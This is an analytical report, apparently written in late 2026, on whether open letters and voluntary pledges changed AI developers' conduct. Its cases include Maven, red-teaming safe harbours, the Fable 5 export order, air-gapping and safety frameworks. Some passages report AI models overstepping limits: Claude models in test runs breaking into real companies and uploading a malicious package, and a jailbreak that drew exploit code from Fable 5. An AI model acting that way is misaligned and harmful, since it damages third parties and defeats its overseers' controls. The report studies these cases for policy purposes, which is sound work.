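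Amodei himself also attributed his change of mind to events, citing early signs of recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. He wrote that proposals to slow down had made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) quotes him as calling the present situation "totally different". Two Anthropic employees had also recently resigned with public warnings, one only days before the essay.

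The break-in can't explain everything either. On 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause and reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. OpenAI's help with the wording of "Pacing the Frontier" may also have begun before the disclosure. People were already worried about self-improving AI, and the break-in probably made that worry more urgent and easier to explain to outsiders.

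The letter may have had a different effect, which was to make concern about the break-in common knowledge. An employee who was privately alarmed could see from the list of signatories that senior people at rival companies were alarmed too, and the rivals could see this as well. Amodei also took the phrase "pace the frontier" from the statement he had signed in July, and Altman repeated it in his reply. The organisers had chosen "pace" as a milder word than "pause", and it let executives support slower progress without supporting the demand they had ignored in 2023.

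Anthropic's delay is the hardest decision to explain. Amodei said no security or safety incident had triggered it, so persuasion may have played a larger part than it did at OpenAI. But he was also asking Congress for a speed limit, and a company that has already slowed down is a more credible advocate. The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares, which had been publicly traded for only a few weeks, rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may explain the rise.

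### What had slowed by December 2026

By early December, OpenAI had interrupted its training twice. The first interruption affected GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, which it then released to a limited group of users. In September, its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Anthropic had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks and, according to Freedom Bunker, had suspended the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, although Hassabis had supported Amodei's call.

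One company's delay can slow the whole field by less than the delay itself. If the leading company delays its next model and its nearest rival carries on as before, the world gets a model of that ability later by the length of the delay or of the leader's head start, whichever is shorter. A leader with a three-week head start that waits six weeks delays the frontier by only three. If the company that waits isn't in the lead, it may not delay the frontier at all. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, but for the same reason a rival could soon catch up.

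The government has not done what the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked either. In early August it set up a voluntary pre-release security review of advanced models, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026), and in September it agreed to the voluntary White House accord with six companies. Both measures deal with how companies test and control their models, but neither gives countries a way to slow development together or to check that the others have slowed.

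## Do letters with a narrow demand achieve more?

The 2023 pause letter could succeed only if every leading laboratory agreed, and the laboratories didn't trust each other. A demand should be easier to grant when one company or government can make the change alone. Five public appeals between 2018 and 2026 made demands of this kind, about a military contract, outside testing of models, a government order, internet access during tests, and the use of famous mathematical problems as benchmarks. Only the appeal about the military contract clearly changed a decision, and its recipient later withdrew part of the concession.

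### Google's staff and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon pilot programme that used AI to interpret drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. In March 2018 the company said its technology would be for "non-offensive uses only", according to Global News. Many employees were not reassured, because better analysis of footage could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. The New York Times reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 of them had signed an internal letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked Google to pull out of Maven and to announce that it would never build "warfare technology".

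Nearly 4,000 people eventually signed the letter, and about a dozen employees resigned in May, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. Researchers outside Google published a separate letter supporting them.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Gizmodo reported that Greene called the backlash terrible for the company. A week later Google published AI principles. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that Google promised to avoid projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. This was less than the employees had asked for. Casilli (2018) pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing* that Google would not develop AI weapons but would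 still work with the military.

There is good evidence that the employees caused this change. Google reversed a position it had defended three months earlier and gave up possible future business, and one of its executives blamed the backlash. Nobody can separate the letter's effect from the effects of the resignations and press coverage. But the letter probably helped produce both, since employees who saw thousands of colleagues' names on it knew they weren't alone.

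The signatories also had power over Google, because it needed skilled engineers and they could easily find work elsewhere. Google could drop Maven without losing much revenue, since it made most of its money from advertising and the project was only a pilot. The employees got Google to leave Maven, but the military kept using AI on drone footage because the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

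Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and companies and governments should work together to support national security. A company can let a contract expire with one decision, but it has to keep choosing to maintain a policy long after the people who demanded it have turned to other issues.

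In April 2026, employees at Google DeepMind and Google's cloud business had to raise the subject again. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that they asked Pichai to block classified AI deals with the Pentagon because they feared lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Far fewer people signed than in 2018, even though Google had grown a great deal since then, and the signers no longer had a company pledge to cite.

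### Protection for outside testers

To find out whether a chatbot will do something dangerous, researchers usually have to try to make it do so. They may need to jailbreak it, which means finding a way around its safeguards. But companies forbid this in their terms of service to prevent misuse. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these terms and their enforcement discouraged honest safety research. Some researchers feared that companies would suspend their accounts or take legal action.

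More than 200 researchers signed an open letter published with the paper. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes its two requests. The first was for a legal safe harbour to protect people who test models in good faith and follow established rules for reporting flaws. The second was for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access, so that companies would be less likely to suspend honest researchers by mistake and could not pick only the evaluators they liked.

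The first request was modest. Software companies already made similar promises to people who look for ordinary security flaws, and the signatories wanted the same protection for research on the safety and trustworthiness of AI models. Any company could offer it without waiting for its competitors.

The results were nevertheless poor. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a later Stanford HAI policy brief by some of the organisers, reports that the letter had over 350 signatories but that few companies gave concrete protection to good-faith research. Leading companies' terms still prohibited independent safety research, such as jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to find out whether it threatened US national security.

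The signatories had little to bargain with. They offered companies free testing, but a company that discourages outside tests avoids some embarrassing findings. Companies also had a better reason to hesitate, since anyone caught misusing a model can claim to be doing research. Independent reviewers could help distinguish research from misuse, but companies would have to give up some control, as they would have under the review board that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022.

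Anthropic took a step in this direction two years later, when it invited security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the website HackerOne. It promised to review their reports but did not mention legal protection. The invitation covered one kind of flaw in one model and was part of Anthropic's response to a government order, so it is poor evidence that the 2024 letter worked.

### The order against Fable 5

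The order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Two days later, cybersecurity specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The letter had 126 signatories, many of them security chiefs or chief executives, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They asked the government to lift the order. Unlike most signatories of open letters about releases, they wanted a model to be more widely available.

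According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness. They seem to have been right. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, who could have disputed it.

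The signatories got what they wanted when the government lifted the order on 30 June, 16 days after the letter. But if officials had accepted the argument, they would have had little reason to insist on changes to Fable 5. A US official told Axios that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to prove the problem was already solved. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency found the company's changes inadequate and demanded more. The agency heads then gradually gave their approval.

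Anthropic's main change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic therefore made its product slightly worse to satisfy officials about a weakness it considered minor.

Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the order if the company did not keep these commitments. When Axios asked him in September whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, he replied that the company had "done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). Lutnick could have cited 126 security experts to justify backing down, but he credited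 Anthropic's compliance.

The order in which access returned is only slightly better evidence that the letter worked. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. This helped people who defend computer systems, a group that included many signatories. But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic had first offered Mythos to a selected group. Officials may just have copied the company's plan.

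Others were also pressing the government. Members of Congress questioned the order in a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* reports that investors warned of Chinese competitors catching up while American models were unavailable. Anthropic had its own reason to settle, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and would find that difficult while the government might switch off its best product.

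The modifications and promises therefore explain the return of access much better than the letter does. The letter may have made officials more willing to settle, but there is no direct evidence of this.

The signatories' reasoning could still influence later decisions. Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools can do, and Amazon's discovery would have scored low on it. The letter probably wasn't the source of this idea, because Anthropic had made the same argument on the evening of the order.

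### Twenty-five Fields medallists

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous unsolved problems as benchmarks. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026) accepted that AI could now solve major problems. But it argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want, and that the companies were harming mathematics by pursuing the proxy.

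The companies kept publishing. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had also been open for decades.

Some of this work may have begun before the declaration, and hiding a finished proof would not help mathematicians. But the medallists objected to treating such problems as a contest, and two companies releasing proofs of the same statement on the same day looks very much like one.

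A paper published on 5 October came closer to what the medallists wanted. An internal Anthropic model had refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems, and the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof before publishing it. People are more likely to learn from a proof that two experts have reworked. Nothing suggests that they reworked it because of the declaration.

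The medallists had great prestige but nothing that the companies needed. An AI company doesn't depend on journals or prizes, and it can post a proof that a computer has checked. Part of the companies' reward was publicity, which mathematicians helped create. Experts have said for decades that a famous problem matters, and they usually say so again when someone solves it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the most important result of the year in computational complexity, at least for now.

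### Cutting models off from the internet

In an October 2026 letter, AI and security researchers asked developers to air-gap models with hacking ability, cutting them off from the internet and other outside networks. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 signatories on the day of publication. The list later grew to 499, according to Infocom, and included Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

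Developers could adopt air-gapping at once, and the signatories wanted it as the default only until there were safer ways to connect such models. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes two broader recommendations. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise containment methods, and developers should report failures to that body, with the failures eventually made public.

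The signatories were responding to the summer's break-ins, some of which an air gap would have prevented. Infocom reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious software package that reached 15 systems before it was removed. A testing partner had accidentally left the environment connected to the internet, and without that connection the models could not have reached those companies, whatever they were trying to do.

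Air-gapping also has a drawback, because testers can't see everything a model could do with internet access. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) described a debate among laboratories and security firms about whether to connect their test environments to the internet. Technology firms had kept such environments isolated for a generation. The signatories were therefore partly defending an old computer security norm, which should be easier than establishing a new one.

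Yann LeCun, who did not sign, called the break-ins engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat, according to iXBT's *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). His view casts doubt on some of the signatories' larger fears, but it gives little reason to reject an air gap, which is an engineering remedy. The signatories blamed poor security practice as well as the models' behaviour.

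Politicians' responses to the broader recommendations varied. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, thought the AI Act already gave enough protection. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing an international council on technological stability, which might do some of what the signatories wanted.

By early December no leading developer appeared to have adopted air-gapping by default because of the letter. If one did, it would be hard to say how much the letter had influenced the decision. OpenAI had said in August that it was tightening the security of its tests, as The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reported, and it had twice interrupted training to repair its security. Outsiders can't see how a company connects its test computers, so without the reporting that the signatories also asked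 for, they might not learn that a company had ignored the advice until after another break-in.

### Narrow demands, insiders and willing addressees

| Appeal | Signatories' power over the addressee | Was the addressee already inclined to agree? | Result by December 2026 | Evidence that the appeal contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | High | No | Contract not renewed; partial pledge, dropped in 2025 | Strong |
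| Outside testing, 2024 | Low | Partly | Few concrete protections | Weak |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Low | Only after changes to the model | Order lifted | Weak |
| Famous problems, September 2026 | Low | No | Companies published more proofs | None |
| Air-gapping, October 2026 | Low | Partly | No known adoption | None so far |

Every appeal included a narrow demand, but only the Maven letter clearly changed a decision, so narrow demands don't explain the difference in results. They may still help, since Google met its employees' specific request about a contract more fully than their general request about warfare.

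Whether insiders signed seems to best explain the letters' results. Google's employees could refuse to do the work or leave, while professors, security specialists and Fields medallists could only try to persuade. But insider signatures aren't enough on their own. "Pacing the Frontier" had over a thousand signatories from AI companies, but their employers could endorse it without changing anything. Insiders probably have the most influence when they ask their own employer for a change it can make without serious harm to its business, and are prepared to leave if it refuses.

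A letter can change less when the company it addresses is already willing to act, even though that willingness seems like an advantage. If a company has a 90% chance of making a change anyway, a letter can raise that chance by at most 10 percentage points, compared with up to 60 points if the chance is 40%.

Five cases are too few to establish any of this. Suppose a researcher compares five letters, only one of which succeeded, on three characteristics that have no effect. If each characteristic belongs to only one letter, chosen at random and independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one will belong to the successful letter and appear to explain its success. Insider power could appear to explain success by the same kind of coincidence, since only the Maven letter had much of it.

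The cases also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of a narrow demand. Google has had eight years to keep or break its promises, while the researchers who asked for air-gapping had waited less than two months. The Maven letter is famous partly because it worked, and similar letters that employers quietly refused may never have become public.

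## Do companies keep the promises they make in public?

Public pressure often leads a company to make a promise, such as Google's 2018 promise about weapons, which it dropped in 2025. Since 2023, AI companies have also made several sets of promises to governments. Researchers who checked some of these found that companies kept them unevenly, and that outsiders often couldn't tell whether companies had kept them.

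### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed a year later. Among other things, they promised to have people try to make their models misbehave before release (red-teaming), to protect unreleased weights from theft, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish reports on what their models can and can't do.

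In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: storing the weights securely, running a programme to detect insider threats, and restricting access to the staff who need it. A company earned a point if the researchers found a document it had published that showed it had met the indicator. They ignored leaks, news reports and anything published after 31 December 2024.

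Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the scores. They disagreed on the rest partly because the commitments were vague. Companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for instance, without saying how. Meta got the point for that commitment because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

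The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst with 13.3%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9% because the detailed scores credit Palantir with full marks, while the text counts it among the 11.)

The 17% measures what companies have told the public about their security, which may be much less than they have done. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories also hardly develop models and have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more without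 much danger.

High scores can be misleading too. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, so they got the points automatically. Without those 32 automatic points, the overall average would be about 50%.

Silence is closer to a breach of the public reporting commitment than of any other, because the companies had promised to publish. They averaged 64% on this commitment. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. Some of the others may not have been required to, since the commitments covered only new models more powerful than existing ones.

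The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%. Wang and colleagues think this gap may reflect how the first group already worked. OpenAI, for example, reported in March 2023 that outside experts had red-teamed GPT-4, four months before it promised to do such testing. To measure the effect of the promises, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and from similar companies that never signed.

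### Does a ranking make companies disclose more?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows change over time better, because researchers have repeated it. Two of the researchers who scored the White House commitments co-wrote it, as did Percy Liang, who also co-wrote the condemnation of GPT-4chan. Each company can score up to 100 points for disclosing how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results.

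| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' own search | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by 7 companies, researchers' search for the other 6 | 40.7 |

Being ranked very probably raised disclosure in 2024. The researchers asked companies to write reports and let them include information they had never published. Companies revealed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company scored in both years revealed something. They would have been unlikely to publish all this at the same time if nobody had asked. Some disclosures were easy to make, such as that they hadn't used human labour to create training data, but several companies also disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

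The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The researchers also made some indicators stricter. For example, a company could once get a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. They also scored xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. The 2025 average of 40.7 might have been considerably higher on the old test.

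Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its 2024 model but not for its next one. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Amazon's by only 2. The same new indicators applied to all three, so a harder test doesn't easily explain why Meta's score fell so much further.

Companies also became less willing to take part. Fourteen submitted reports in 2024 and seven in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy. The researchers scored some important companies anyway, using only what those companies had already published.

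The five large American companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The top three, led by IBM with 95 points, all sell mainly to businesses. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, such companies got about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, in which case they may have done more for transparency than the ranking did.

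### Two safety reports that came late

By 2025, leading laboratories usually published a safety report, called a system card or model card, when they released an important model. This norm should be easier to enforce than most, because anyone can see whether a report exists.

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, without a safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google's good record on public reporting had not guaranteed a report for this model. It scored 86% in that category in the study of the White House commitments, which used evidence up to three months before the release.

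Google published a six-page model card in April. Fortune quoted Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, who called the card's information about safety tests "meager". Google denied that it had broken its commitments and said it would publish a fuller report when the final version of the model was ready. By that reasoning, a company could delay its report for as long as it called a model unfinished, even while the public was using the model.

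Google added on 28 April that outside testers had examined the model, but did not name them. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, its later technical reports did not name them either, or say whether any government had taken part. Time magazine reported that Google had not given the British government's AI Security Institute access before the release.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians used an open letter, published by PauseAI, to accuse Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The letter came too late to have caused the reports. Google published the model card within days of Nolan and Kahn's article, so the earlier criticism may have hurried the company, but Google may have been about to publish the card anyway.

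xAI went further in July and released Grok 4 with no safety report at all. It said it had tested the model internally but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes objections from researchers at two of its rivals. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even the Chinese company DeepSeek customarily published such reports. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless".

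Barak and Marks worked for competitors, which calls for some caution, but their complaints are good evidence that the norm existed. In Bicchieri's terms, people in the industry believed that others published safety reports and expected xAI to do the same. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so its critics could not accuse it of breaking them.

xAI eventually published a model card for Grok 4, dated 20 August, about six weeks after the release. Both companies therefore complied in the end, which suggests that the norm had some force, though less over when to publish than over whether to. A late report is still useful for hosted models like these, which the developer can restrict if readers find something alarming.

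### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework explaining how it will measure severe risks from its models and the thresholds above which it considers those risks intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model. According to the law firm Freshfields, the original signatories agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

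*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by late 2025. The list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, shows which eight had not. Six had published nothing that qualified: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which released GLM-5.3 in 2026. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

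A company can keep this part of the promise by putting a document on its website, so 12 out of 20 is a poor result. Three of the eight that didn't publish were Chinese and the others came from several countries, so the failure wasn't limited to Chinese companies. None of the eight appears to have suffered much for it. The companies that did publish included most of the leading Western developers, and some of these, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, had already published frameworks in 2023, before Seoul.

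Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more troubled by vague wording, which made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Each company also sets its own thresholds and usually decides for itself whether a model has reached them.

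Outside reviewers could help by checking whether a company follows its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a 2025 paper that argues for such reviews, reports that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commission them. But reviewers can only check a company's conduct against the commitments in its framework.

A company can also rewrite its framework instead of breaking it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI and may grade harshly. But its claim that companies weakened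 their commitments is easier to check than its grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published commitment.

### The White House accord gets deadlines

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, after several of their chief executives had called for slower development, had no dates in it. On 3 December the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force and set some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

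| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Apply minimum standards of its own to those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

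Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise and publicly verifiable. The deadlines make the accord more precise, though in the last one companies promise only to "aim" for a meeting. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that the controls should keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a fairly specific response to the summer's break-ins.

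The accord is much weaker on verification. It sets no deadline for auditors to finish or for companies to publish the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that companies have no common auditor or testing method, so each can choose its own. The choice of method can greatly affect the results, as it did when IBM retested its own facial analysis software and reported far fewer errors than outside researchers had found.

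A company could therefore meet every deadline without the public learning whether its controls work. The auditors may still be useful, because a board that receives a bad report in writing will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know.

### The Paris Call and its missing signatories

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France organised. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face.

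The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of serious incidents and shut down systems that go wrong. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that people can compare models. The format could help with the problem Stelling and colleagues found, because it is harder to be vague on a form everyone has to fill in.

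But the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and they promised outside testing only "where appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked a means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Mistral signed it even though, in late 2025, METR still listed the company among those that had not published the framework they promised in Seoul.

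BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. No Chinese developer signed it either. A system of early warnings loses much of its value if it leaves out some of the most capable models, since a dangerous flaw in one company's model may well exist in another's. Google and Meta have at least signed the White House accord, while Microsoft has signed only the Paris Call. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that have signed both. Others can still sign the declaration.

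### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said that governments would have to back them with regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. California was the first in the United States to do so, with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must now publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part.

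SB 53 made two voluntary practices legal duties, and it covers much of what critics had found missing from Google's and xAI's releases. A company that now released a model like Grok 4 without a report would risk a fine as well as criticism. Google's defence of its delay might not work under the law. However, the law exempts access that a developer gives mainly to evaluate a model, and a company might try to stretch this exemption to cover a public preview.

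The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. They can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show compliance, but they must obey the Act either way. The Transparency Index may have contributed to these rules, since Wan and colleagues report that legislators drew on its first edition for the transparency requirements.

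The maximum fine is much smaller under SB 53 than under the AI Act. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the AI Act allows up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. A company with revenue of $10 billion could therefore be fined up to $300 million under the AI Act, but only $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue, for each violation of SB 53. The smaller fine would hardly affect a decision about a profitable release, although a lawsuit by California's attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

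There is little evidence yet of how the laws have changed companies' behaviour. Companies that signed the European code scored slightly higher on the 2025 Transparency Index than those that didn't, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The Index also scored models that the researchers and companies had chosen in May 2025, before either law applied to them. If a new edition showed that disclosure had since risen on the points the laws cover and stayed the same on the others, that would be much better evidence of the laws' effect.

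Six months after SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute reported that companies had weakened their commitments. The law does not prevent this, because it requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. The law also gives companies a new reason to promise less, since a broken promise can now lead to a fine. Vague wording protects them too, because an attorney general would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" precautions, whereas it is easy to prove that a company published no report.

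## Does public condemnation divide people or set a useful precedent?

When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, researchers at rival companies publicly condemned the company. People who want more careful releases disagree about whether such condemnation helps. Some believe it divides a field whose members need to cooperate, while others believe it sets a precedent that will lead later developers to behave better. Nobody appears to have tested either belief on AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from human rights campaigns, court rulings, surveys of the public and the history of biology.

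### Two arguments

Suppose a researcher publishes a model that most colleagues privately consider careless. While the discussion is only about the release, the researcher's friends can admit it was a mistake. Once hundreds of people have signed a statement against the researcher, admitting it means siding with the accusers, so friends and fans defend the release out of loyalty. Colleagues with mixed views say nothing because both camps would attack them. The statement also draws attention to the model, and some people who had never heard of it download it. The signatories now look less like neutral experts, which may make people less likely to listen when they warn about something worse.

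One argument for public condemnation is that it teaches newcomers what the field considers unacceptable. Someone who learned machine learning from online videos has no supervisor to explain this. A signed statement can explain it and show that many people disapprove, even if the accused never changes their mind. A host can also cite the statement when it removes a similar model, and a legislator can cite it as evidence that experts consider the practice wrong. Newcomers learn from silence too, because if nobody objects to one careless release, the next developer can fairly say that nobody seemed to mind.

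Public condemnation divides people only if it lowers trust in the critics or makes their opponents more stubborn. For it to set a useful precedent, onlookers have to notice it, revise their beliefs about what others will accept, and then behave differently. Both could happen at once, since a statement that angers a developer's fans may still warn everyone else.

### What Nature lost by endorsing a candidate

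Some of the best evidence that experts can lose trust by taking sides comes from a study of the scientific journal *Nature*, which in 2020 endorsed Joe Biden for US president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the endorsement's effect on 4,260 American adults in summer 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. The table shows how much the endorsement changed their trust, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

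| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

All the losses among Trump supporters were statistically significant, but the gain of 0.11 was the only significant change among Biden supporters. Zhang also offered participants articles about new Covid variants and vaccines. Among Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37.1% asked for the article from *Nature*, and the share was 14.2 percentage points lower among those who had. The endorsement did not noticeably change what either group thought of the two candidates.

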